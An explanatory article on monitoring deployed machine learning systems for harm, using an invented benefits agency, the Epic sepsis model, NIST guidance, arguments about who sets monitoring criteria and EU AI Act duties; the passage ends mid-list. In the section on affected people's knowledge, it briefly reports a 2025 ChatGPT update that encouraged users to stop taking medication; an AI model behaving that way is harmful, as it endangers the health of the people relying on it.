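# Monitoring deployed machine learning systems for harm in high-stakes decisions

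## What harm monitoring is and why testing before launch is not enough

Machine learning systems use past records to estimate, for example, how likely it is that a borrower will repay, a patient is developing an infection, or a benefit claim contains an error. Banks, hospitals and public agencies use these estimates in high-stakes decisions, meaning decisions that can seriously affect someone's health, income, liberty, family or access to services. Often one organisation, the provider, builds the system and another, the deployer, uses it to make decisions, though a large hospital or bank may do both. The affected people, many of whom never use the software, are those the decisions are about and others who bear the consequences, such as the children of a claimant whose payment stops.

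The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines post-deployment monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement made once a system is at least partly in operation. Monitoring for harm is narrower and aims to find out whom the use of a system harms, and how badly.

A harm is a setback to a person's interests that the system's use contributed to. A prediction error doesn't always cause harm, because a caseworker may catch it before anyone is affected. Harm can also follow from a correct prediction. For example, if the system correctly flags a mistake in an applicant's form, the applicant may wait two months for an office to resolve it and miss a rent payment.

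To monitor for harm, a deployer needs a monitoring criterion, which defines the quantity to measure, the groups to measure it for, and the level that counts as unacceptable. It also needs an alarm threshold, which is the level of evidence at which someone must investigate or act. The two are separate because a rate can cross the unacceptable level for a month by chance.

### An invented benefits agency

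In this invented example, a city benefits agency receives 40,000 applications a year. A machine learning system scores each one for the chance that it contains an error or fraud, and staff investigate the 4,000 with the highest scores. An investigation delays payment, and in most cases the investigators find nothing wrong and clear the applicant.

| Invented figures, one year | Applicants | Investigated | Investigated, then cleared | Problem confirmed |
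|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8,000 | 1,200 (15%) | 900 | 300 |
| Everyone else | 32,000 | 2,800 (8.75%) | 1,820 | 980 |
| All | 40,000 | 4,000 (10%) | 2,720 | 1,280 |

Group A is a subgroup: a part of the population that shares some characteristic, such as age, disability, ethnicity, first language or neighbourhood.

The 2,720 applicants whom staff investigated and then cleared are false positives, people the system flagged who did not have the problem. A false negative is an application with a real problem that scored too low for anyone to look at. The invented agency cannot count its false negatives because checking a prediction requires an outcome label, a record of whether the application had a problem, and here only an investigation produces one. Statisticians call such labels selective because the decision to investigate determines who has one.

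A system is calibrated if its scores match how often the predicted outcome occurs. If it gives 100 applicants a 30% chance of a problem, about 30 of them should turn out to have one. A system can be calibrated across all applicants even though its scores are too high for one subgroup and too low for another.

Relative risk is a group's rate of harm divided by the rate in the whole population. If the harm is a delay for someone who had done nothing wrong, the invented rates are 11.25% for group A (900 out of 8,000) and 6.8% for all applicants (2,720 out of 40,000). Group A's relative risk is therefore about 1.65.

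### Uptime, accuracy and drift

Organisations that monitor software already track measures other than harm, such as uptime, accuracy and drift. Uptime is the share of time the service is running. Accuracy is how well predictions match outcome labels. Drift is change over time in the people scored or in how their data relate to their outcomes.

If the invented agency's system never went down, 32% of investigations confirmed a problem every year, and the mix of applicants held steady, monitors for uptime, accuracy and drift would all look normal. Yet 900 people a year in Group A would still face needless delays, almost twice the rate for everyone else. Overall accuracy pools the groups and counts each error the same, however much it harms the person. A drift monitor compares the system with its own past, so a disparity present on the first day becomes part of the baseline.

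A recent British trial has the same limit. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated the monitoring of two commercial chest X-ray products at two NHS trusts. Their platform tracked the quality of the incoming images, how often each product reported each finding given the patient's age and sex, and how often human readers accepted the output. None of this required confirmed diagnoses, so it is practical to run continuously. The alarm for a product's findings required evidence that the odds of a positive result had doubled or halved against the baseline, so a product that had missed the same kinds of tumour since installation would not have triggered it.

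NIST AI 800-4 sorts monitoring into six categories. The right-hand column applies each to the invented agency.

| Category | What it measures | At the invented agency |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether functions and features still work as intended | Share of investigations that confirm a problem |
| Operational | Infrastructure and level of service | Hours when scoring is unavailable |
| Human factors | Interactions between people and the system | How often caseworkers overrule a score |
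| Security | Openness to attack and misuse | Attempts to tamper with scores |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Whether notices to applicants meet legal requirements |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide downstream effects | Whether one group bears more of the delays |

The categories come from what practitioners and researchers already discuss. Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation drafted a list using 23 papers and responses from three large language models. In April and May 2025 they held separate workshops with 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts, and 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. (These figures total 216, but the report gives a total of over 250.) Two reviewers then revised the list by sorting statements from the workshops and excerpts from the literature review, which had grown to 87 papers. The report focuses mainly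 on generative AI, which produces text or images, but Rao and colleagues consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning too.

None of the six categories is named after the people whose cases are being decided. Human factors comes closest, but most of the problems under it concern users, who at a benefits agency are the caseworkers. Harm to applicants appears mainly under large-scale impacts. A workshop participant asked there how to tell whether certain groups suffer adverse events disproportionately, and the report notes that it is difficult to record a harm that is spread over thousands of people and invisible in any single case. The report also briefly discusses reporting by individuals. Aggregated individual reporting collects such reports from affected people about one system and combines them to find patterns that call for action.

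The make-up of the workshops may explain the gap. The roles listed for the largest workshop are compute providers, deployers, third-party evaluators and academic researchers. A deployer could assign someone to each category and still have nobody responsible for checking what happens to the people it scores, unless it makes that part of someone's job.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals began using it. Epic reported an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops the condition than to one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance,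 and 1 is perfect.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked that performance at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. An external validation tests a model on people and in a place that played no part in building it. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients over ten months in 2018 and 2019. They defined sepsis by criteria close to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and ignored scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

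Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, about 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6 or higher, it flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It therefore caught 843 cases and raised 6,128 false alarms, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. In all but 183 of the 843 cases it caught, doctors gave timely antibiotics anyway.

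Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the outcome label. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model trained on those labels learns to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians will recognise, and when. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition. Epic told MedCity News (2021) that the model helped clinicians intervene early, and that hospital administrators could see its full formula and inputs.

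The Michigan study measured prediction errors, not injuries. Doctors treat many patients whatever the score, so missing alerts could have harmed at most the 1,709 patients whose cases the model missed, and possibly far fewer. False alarms may also have done harm by taking attention from other patients, which the study's design could not measure. Monitoring for harm would also require finding out which patients got treatment late and whether the alerts made a difference.

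Later studies found that the model's performance depended heavily on the hospital. It did worse in centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that it caught 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that AUCs in published validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

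Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it over 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version outperformed the original at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. An audit found no marked differences in its performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity after accounting for differences in sepsis rates. False alarms remained common, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis arising within the next 12 hours. The study did not test whether the new version saves lives. As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan findings, 95 health care organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the original.

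### Why some harms appear only in use

Several kinds of testing are worth doing before launch, and *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) describes what each can establish. A test on old records measures how well the predictions match known results. In a reader study, professionals work with the tool under controlled conditions. In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases, but staff do not see its output. A silent trial at the invented agency would have shown that group A, a fifth of the applicants, received 30% of the top 4,000 scores. But because the scores would not have led to any investigations, the trial could not have shown how long investigations take or how a delay affects a household.

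The same system produces different results in a new setting. At Michigan, Wong, Currey and colleagues set the revised Epic model's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and it correctly left 83% of patients without sepsis unflagged. About 41 in every 1,000 visits involved sepsis, so the model would flag about 25 true cases and 163 false ones, and 13% of flagged patients would have the condition. In a test set of 500 patients with sepsis and 500 without, the same model would flag 300 true cases and 85 false ones, so 78% of flagged patients would have sepsis. Developers often enrich their test sets with positive cases in this way, for good technical reasons, but a buyer who applies the resulting percentage to an ordinary ward will expect far fewer false alarms than the staff will get. The right alert threshold also varies by place. The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one health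 system and 37 at another.

Drift can also degrade a model's performance after launch. Luis and colleagues list replacement scanners, new imaging protocols and changes in how common a disease is among the causes in radiology. Decline is not inevitable, and in their own trial the output of both products stayed stable for most findings at the one site where they could analyse it. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) describes a COVID-19 X-ray tool whose AUC moved between 0.66 and 0.74 during 19 weeks of use, but chance alone can produce swings of that size. To tell chance from decline while data are still arriving, an analyst needs a sequential test, which they can check repeatedly without losing control of the false-alarm rate.

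The way staff use a system can also change. In the NHS trial, four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the products' output on 180 X-rays, in ten sessions over three months. Agreement held steady at one trust and rose at the other, which a single test before launch would not have shown. Luis and colleagues suspect growing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This is plausible but unproven, because without confirmed diagnoses to compare against, we can't rule out that the readers learned where the products were reliable.

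Staff reactions can also alter the evidence. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that researchers use to evaluate the alert. This is an example of performativity, in which a prediction, or the action it prompts, affects the predicted outcome. Wong, Currey and colleagues accept that it may have inflated their accuracy figures, though sepsis rates at the four health systems did not change when the new version was introduced.

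The hardest harms to test for in advance are those nobody has thought of. Conteh and colleagues describe a healthcare algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were and so kept many of them out of extra-care programmes. It was already in common use when researchers examined it. At the invented agency, applicants who hear about the delays might borrow at high interest or stop applying. The agency has no score or outcome label for people who never apply, so even a perfect audit of its records would miss them.

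### How many organisations monitor

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a national survey by the American Hospital Association. In 2024, 51% of the hospitals approached replied, and the results are weighted to account for those that did not. Of all US hospitals, 71% used predictive AI built into their electronic records. Of these, 58% had evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after deployment, 79% had done so for at least some, and 18% said they did not know.

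Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, used the same survey and found that 58.1% of hospitals that had adopted predictive AI checked most or all of their models in some way. Since 71% of US hospitals use predictive AI, that is roughly 41% of all US hospitals.

Even that figure is a generous measure of harm monitoring. The survey category combines continuous monitoring with evaluation after launch, which could happen only once, and hospitals reported their own practices, typically through the chief information officer. Bias checks were about as common. Among hospitals using models, 57% had evaluated all or most of them for bias, while 21% did not know. Neither the monitoring figure nor the bias figure shows whether anyone traced what happened to patients.

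Hospitals also differ in their capacity to check AI systems. Among hospitals that belonged to a larger system, 86% used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Chang and colleagues found that hospitals in larger systems were also more likely to report checking accuracy and bias locally. The amount of AI to check is growing. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier.

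## Deciding who sets the criteria

Before a deployer can monitor for harm, someone has to decide what counts as harm and how much is too much. Data can inform that decision but can't settle it. At the invented benefits agency, the same year's figures can make group A's position look alarming or mild. Staff investigated and cleared 11.25% of group A's applicants, about twice the 5.7% for everyone else. But among the people they investigated, staff cleared 75% in group A and 65% elsewhere, a much smaller gap. If the agency had picked its 4,000 cases at random, about 800 would have come from group A instead of 1,200.

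Anyone who picks one of these figures has already made several judgements. They may count only the delay as harm, or also missed rent and the distress of being accused. They may consider only the applicant, or the applicant's children too. They may compare the harm with what happens to other applicants, with the agency's earlier practice, or with having no checks at all. Someone must also decide how much harm is tolerable. The invented agency needlessly delays three people in group A for each problem it confirms there, and just under two elsewhere, but calculation alone can't settle whether three is too many.

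Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, argue that choosing a metric therefore needs its own justification, in two steps. The first goes from a concept, such as fairness, to a conception, meaning a particular view of what fairness requires. The second goes from that conception to a metric. Someone who thinks no group should suffer more needless delay than another will compare 11.25% with 5.7%, while someone who thinks an investigation should be equally well founded whoever it concerns will compare 75% with 65%, so the two can disagree even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

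*Measuring What Matters* (2025) works backwards from existing measures to the harms behind them. It records whether each of 791 published measures of AI ethics came with an explicit criterion, such as equal rates of positive predictions across groups, and links each measure to a type of harm. These types include allocative harm, such as a refused loan, and representational harm, such as reinforcing a stereotype. A needless fraud investigation could cause both, but the relative risk of delay would capture only the allocative harm.

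Software engineers usually say that a system's purpose determines what to monitor. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and concluded that the choice of targets and thresholds depends on the system's goals and operating setting. That conclusion does not specify whose goals these are. Participants in the NIST workshops asked who should do the monitoring and who could act on the findings, and Rao and colleagues list both as open questions.

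### What each candidate can see and change

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) compares the organisations that might collect reports of harm, and much of the comparison also applies to setting criteria. The provider knows the software best. If it runs the system itself, it also knows when it changed a feature, can gather more data quickly and can fix a fault directly, but it may define the scope too narrowly or ignore results it dislikes. A provider that sells to others has the further problem that it rarely learns what happened to a person after its software produced a score.

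Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) interviewed ten AI practitioners for *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. Eight said their organisation's commercial interests could conflict with what they learned from stakeholders. One had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, but managers addressed only the damage to the company's reputation.

A deployer sees more of the consequences, including decisions, appeals and complaints. It can change how many cases staff investigate, let them overrule scores, or stop using the system. Dai and colleagues give the example of a hospital group that collects clinicians' reports about an AI note-taking product. The group can't rewrite the software, but it can change how clinicians use it and press the supplier for corrections. The deployer also has a conflict of interest, because it chose the system and keeps the savings. It may also see less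 than an outsider would expect. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) examined a tool for allocating housing assistance while a public agency was testing it. One of the staff who would use the tool wanted concrete information on its downstream effects but had no way to get any.

Professional experts, such as doctors and social workers, know which records are trustworthy and how a late decision affects a patient or a family. The dispute over Epic's sepsis model centred on when sepsis begins, a question that needs clinical knowledge. But experts see mainly the cases that reach them, may be judging their own work, and usually advise without deciding. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), which proposes a system for sorting complaints to New York's buildings department, shows how their knowledge differs from that of affected people. Intake staff improved the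 procedure by explaining that they need to choose between classifying a complaint now, holding it for a batch and escalating it. Tenant organisations in the South Bronx and Central Brooklyn objected that the city acknowledged complaints without any visible follow-up. Their views changed the system's aim, and keeping housing units available became an explicit objective.

A legislature or regulator has a public mandate and can compel others to act. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) propose that governments lead this monitoring. They argue that civil society groups now do most of it with little access to company data, while companies have few incentives to share. Governments can require reports, encourage voluntary ones as a neutral party, and pay for follow-up. Stein and colleagues suggest starting cheaply,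 by watching public sources for incidents, and then considering mandatory reports of major incidents and an ombudsman who would take reports of harm from citizens. They write mainly about language-based AI, but say that most of their recommendations apply to other systems.

They also acknowledge that usage records contain private information, that industry-funded monitoring can be poor, and that companies will want to keep commercial data secret. Governments that promised full confidentiality in other industries have faced conflicts between commercial activity and public safety. Transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. The argument that government is neutral is weakest where government itself deploys the system, as at the invented agency, although a national regulator would be more distant from the system than the city. A regulator also needs expertise,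 and Rao and colleagues cite a finding that many US federal agencies lack critical capacity for overseeing algorithms. Even a capable regulator is better placed to set a national minimum than to notice that applicants in one neighbourhood are giving up.

Kim and colleagues favour assessment by an independent body because it has no stake in the system's success. But outsiders have less access to the system. Kim and colleagues tried their method on the housing tool and on a private firm's document-tagging system, interviewing 11 people in all, but did not collect the data, performance results or documentation needed to judge outcomes. One of the six experts they consulted, a corporate lawyer, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to such an assessment. Outsiders also can't change the system, so they rely on publicity or legal pressure, and many run out of money. Dai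 and colleagues note that UberCheats, a browser extension for auditing Uber, no longer exists.

Of all the candidates to set the criteria, affected people have the least formal power. They can't see the model, and a single applicant can't tell whether a delay is part of a pattern. Still, there are three arguments for giving them authority over the criteria, and each supports a different kind of power.

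### They know of harms that records miss

Some harms, such as a household's new debts or a decision not to apply again, never enter an agency's records. The people affected know about them, so criteria written without their input will probably leave the harms out.

This reasoning draws on feminist philosophy of science. In her 1988 essay "Situated Knowledges", Donna Haraway argued that all knowledge comes from a particular position. Sandra Harding argued that research which starts from the lives of marginalised people can expose assumptions that powerful groups share and therefore overlook. She called the result "strong objectivity". Neither held that marginalised people are automatically right, and Haraway warned against romanticising their view.

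Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) gives another reason why such knowledge may go unused. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice about a speaker's identity leads a hearer to give them less credibility than they deserve. Fricker's main example is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black defendant whose truthful evidence a white jury dismisses. Benefits claimants face a version of this risk, because staff may doubt a claimant's complaint about a system once that system has flagged the claimant for possible fraud.

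Fricker also described hermeneutical injustice, in which people lack the shared concepts to make sense of what has happened to them. This is a reason not to rely on complaints alone. An applicant who has never heard of the scoring system knows only that a payment was late, and can't report the score as the cause.

Dai and colleagues cite a case in which people outside a company noticed a problem that its own testing had missed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The case only partly supports the argument, because those users could see the faulty output themselves. The problem also affected a great many people and was easy to share, whereas a harm confined to a small group might never attract attention.

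People who come forward tend to have time, confidence and fluency in the official language, so they may not represent everyone the system affects. Dai and colleagues accept that groups report problems at different rates and that some people may try to game the system. An unrepresentative group can still help discover a harm, since one accurate account is enough to start looking and the agency can then measure how common the problem is. Representativeness matters much more when participants decide how much harm is tolerable. For those decisions, the agency could draw people at random from those it has scored, including those it investigated and cleared, instead of waiting for volunteers.

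Another objection is that affected people lack technical knowledge. A staff member in the housing pilot told Kim and colleagues that people in need of housing might not understand the interview questions at all, but the staff member had struggled with them too, which points to a problem with the questions. Affected communities also need no technical background to answer the interview guide's question about how they think the model could affect them. Someone can judge whether a two-month delay is acceptable without knowing how the model computes a score, as long as an adviser explains what each option would change.

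However, knowledge alone doesn't justify authority. An expert witness knows things the court does not, but doesn't decide the case. The argument from knowledge supports only a right to propose criteria and receive a reasoned answer.

### They bear the cost

A criterion sets the amount of harm that an organisation will accept. At the hypothetical agency, catching errors saves public money, but the 2,720 applicants whom staff investigate and clear face delays. A party that benefits while others bear the harm has a reason to set the limit too high. Giving the people harmed a say in the limit corrects for that, and here they are claiming more than a right to be consulted.

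But affected people aren't all harmed in the same way. In child protection, they include the parent whom officials wrongly investigate and the child whom nobody visits. If the invented agency keeps its total at 4,000 investigations, fewer investigations in group A means more for everyone else. Taxpayers and future applicants also have a stake. So the argument supports joint agreement on the limit but doesn't justify letting one group set it alone.

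Disagreement within a community is easier to handle if the list of harms is separate from the limits. The agency can monitor both delays and false accusations even if applicants disagree about which is worse. When two limits conflict, a panel of affected people needs a voting rule and a way to publish minority views, much as courts and legislatures do.

The work would also burden people who already suffer the delays. They would have to give up evenings to read statistics, often unpaid, while the agency's managers attend on salary. Dai and colleagues warn that people will not report problems if it takes too much effort. Kallina and colleagues list how to reward representatives of at-risk communities as an open research question. A fair starting point is to pay panel members what the agency pays outside experts, and to have the agency gather the evidence so that a harm counts even if nobody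 had the energy to complain about it.

### Consent has to be renewable

Dai and colleagues argue, by analogy with government, that people subject to a decision system need a way to raise problems together after its launch, and that those who run it must take those problems seriously. Projects for "democratic AI" mostly ask for the public's views during development, as if holding an election. But in the tradition of Locke and Rousseau, a government's legitimacy depends on its citizens' continuing consent, so they must be able to object to what it is doing now and to withdraw that consent.

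The analogy with government is weaker for a bank, because a customer who dislikes its system can try another bank. Switching helps less if several banks use the same software, and people dealing with a benefits or child protection agency can't go elsewhere. Even if voters hold those agencies to account, an election settles hundreds of issues at once, and a small group can lose every time.

Dai and colleagues concede that they write about a general public and leave out "counterpublics", Nancy Fraser's term for the forums in which marginalised groups work out their own view of their interests. Giving "the public" a say in the criteria might therefore do little for group A. Dai and colleagues also suggest that combined reports could help form what Rousseau called the general will, which aims at the common good. But Rousseau distinguished the general will from the sum of private wishes, and a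 tally of complaints seems closer to that sum.

A larger gap is that consent means little if people cannot withdraw it. In the reporting scheme that Dai and colleagues propose, the organisation that collects the reports decides how to respond. People can submit reports, but the argument from consent requires that they also have the power to stop or change something.

Any such power makes capture a danger. An agency that selects, pays and briefs a panel can usually get the answer it wants. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on US federal programmes for cities, described this in "A Ladder of Citizen Participation". The ladder has eight rungs:

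| Arnstein's grouping | Rungs, from the bottom up | What participants get |
|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | Manipulation, therapy | Officials try to educate or "cure" them |
| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation | A hearing, with no assurance that anything will change |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | A share of the decision, or all of it |

Surveying claimants is consultation, and giving one claimant a seat on a board of twelve is placation, because the other members can outvote them. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 research articles, which found that most projects involved stakeholders without letting them influence the core objectives. One person they interviewed described pressure to get the answers management wanted.

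The panel is better protected if it can choose its own chair and technical adviser, get its budget from outside the agency, and publish its own statements. But a member who depends on the agency for next month's rent still has good reason to keep quiet.

### Who is involved now

Affected people are seldom even consulted. Kallina and colleagues first analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, to see why they recommend involving stakeholders. Twenty-six of the organisations hoped to rebalance decision power, and 15 mentioned public scrutiny and monitoring. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, recruiting 99 through a paid research platform and the rest through their own online networks. Most questions concerned one system that the respondent had worked on, so that the answers would describe experience rather than good intentions.

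| Group | Practitioners who said the system affected it | Practitioners who said they involved it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |
| General public | 28% | 4% |

These are shares of practitioners, not of organisations. Even if all of the 11% who involved non-users were among the 32% who knew that their system affected non-users, about two-thirds of that 32% left them out. Practitioners more often involved typical end users (58%) and domain experts (23%). Statistical tests found no sign that practitioners were more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it, but only about 14 respondents involved non-users, so the survey could have missed a modest difference. Developers (44%), senior executives (35%) and in-house lawyers (35%) most often decided whom to involve.

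Outsiders also had little influence because they were often involved late. The most common methods, prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), usually come after the main decisions. None of the ten interviewees had seen a team set a system's objectives together with users or affected people.

The survey asked about development, so it offers only indirect evidence on monitoring. Its respondents were mostly men in the UK, and the invitation may have attracted people already interested in participation. If so, the true figures could be even lower. Research on monitoring points the same way. The practitioner surveys that Naveed and colleagues reviewed had 720 participants, and the interview studies had 126. The listed roles include engineers, managers, business stakeholders and domain experts, but not the people about whom the systems make decisions. Naveed and colleagues also found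 that it is still unresolved who owns monitoring requirements and who must act on problems.

### A workable division of authority

No candidate has the knowledge, power and independence to set the criteria alone, so they need to divide the work. Kim and colleagues use a grid with six roles, including "impacted communities", on one axis and the stages of a system's life on the other. They leave the cells blank because responsibilities differ between systems. The table shows a similar grid filled in for the invented agency, including a panel of 12 people drawn at random from those the agency has scored.

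| Decision (invented agency) | Who proposes | Who must agree | Who can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a harm or group to watch | Anyone, including applicants, caseworkers and the provider | The agency or the panel; one is enough | The independent body, if no obtainable data could measure it |
| Choosing the measure | Professional experts | The independent body | The panel, if the measure misses the harm it raised |
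| Setting the unacceptable level | The agency and the panel | Both | The regulator, if the level is weaker than the law allows |
| Publishing criteria, results and rejected proposals | The independent body | Nobody else | Nobody, though it must remove personal details |

Adding a harm to the list is deliberately easy because affected people's main advantage is knowing what the records leave out. The agency and the applicants must both sign off on what level of harm is unacceptable, because they stand to lose different things. The provider has no vote, but it must explain how the system works and what it can change.

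Organisations are most likely to omit the panel's share in setting the level. *Scaling the Queue* recommends suspending the New York system if demographic disparity exceeds its baseline by a margin fixed in advance, if defect detection falls below current practice over 60 days, or if staff friction reaches a set level. The level for staff friction would come from a survey of dispatchers, but tenants have no equivalent say. None of the three conditions measures the loss of housing, which tenants' organisations had helped to put on the agenda.

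Requiring joint agreement can lead to deadlock. In the invented example, suppose the panel wants a maximum relative risk of 1.2 and the agency wants 1.5. The independent body could then choose one of the two final offers unchanged, which gives both sides a reason to be moderate. Relative risk compares a group's rate with the rate for all applicants, so group A's is 11.25% divided by 6.8%, or about 1.65. This exceeds both proposed limits, so the agency would have to respond even before the dispute was settled. The limits would expire after a year unless both sides signed again, so consent would have to be renewed each year. If they could not agree, the same procedure would apply.

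The independent body's access to data and results can't depend on goodwill, given what the corporate lawyer told Kim and colleagues. The city can write that access into its contract with the provider before it buys the system, when it has the most bargaining power. Binding the agency itself requires a local ordinance or a national law.

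## Meeting the legal duties to monitor

Some laws require providers and deployers to monitor their systems, keep records and report serious harm, but few specify how much harm is too much. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act, but most of its monitoring duties have yet to take practical effect.

### The AI Act's postponed dates

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses that the Act lists, such as scoring people for credit or assessing their eligibility for public benefits, and systems that are part of products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The duties for listed uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them because technical standards and national regulators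 were not ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | General start date, which still covers incident reports, complaints and explanations |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on providers' monitoring plans is due |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for listed uses, including the deployer's duties |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products |
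| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

The postponement covers the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements such a system must meet. The provider's duties to monitor and to report incidents are in another chapter, which formally applied from 2 August 2026. But these duties concern only high-risk systems, so on the most natural reading they have little practical effect until December 2027. The right to complain is already more useful, because it covers breaches of any part of the Act, including its bans on certain practices.

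If a provider puts a system on the market before the new start date, the high-risk rules apply only once someone significantly changes its design. Under the amending regulation, this depends on when the first unit went on the market, so a provider can go on selling copies of an unchanged model. Public authorities still have to comply by August 2030, but a bank using an unchanged credit model has no final deadline.

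### What providers must watch and report

In the European Commission's consolidated text of the amended EU AI Act, Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a written plan. Deployers may supply some of the data. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The plan is part of the technical documentation, which regulators can inspect but the provider need not publish.

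The stated purpose of monitoring is to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, which cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The risk management requirement covers harm, since the provider must consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. However, the Act doesn't define what rate of needless investigations, or what gap between groups, is unacceptable. The provider also decides which data are relevant.

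The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan. The 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due three months before the rules for listed uses begin.

Article 73 covers serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
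- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report an incident to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on sale. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate and correct the problem, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the incident involves fundamental rights,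 the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect them, such as an equality regulator.

*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for being vague about when an incident becomes serious. The Commission was due to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but it had released only a draft for comment by 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

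The vagueness matters most for harms that are small in each case but large in total. Suppose the invented benefits agency were in an EU country. Its system needlessly delays payment to 900 people in group A each year, but nothing has malfunctioned and few of the delays would seriously damage anyone's health. The provider would probably have to report the delays only if the disparity breached fundamental rights law, for example as unlawful discrimination by ethnicity. Somebody would have to compare the groups to discover such a breach, and the reporting duty begins only when the provider or deployer becomes aware of an incident.

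### What deployers must do

Article 26 requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. If those instructions call for a quarterly accuracy check but don't mention delays, the deployer can follow them without ever counting the people it delays.

If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the regulator, and stop using the system until the risk is resolved. It must report a serious incident immediately, to the provider first. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following existing financial rules on internal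 governance.

A deployer that controls the system's automatic logs must keep them for at least six months. That minimum is too short for the yearly comparison in the invented example, because the agency could delete January's logs before it had December's results. Anyone planning to monitor for harm will need to keep logs for longer, within the limits of data protection law.

Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of such public services. The assessment must describe:

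- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
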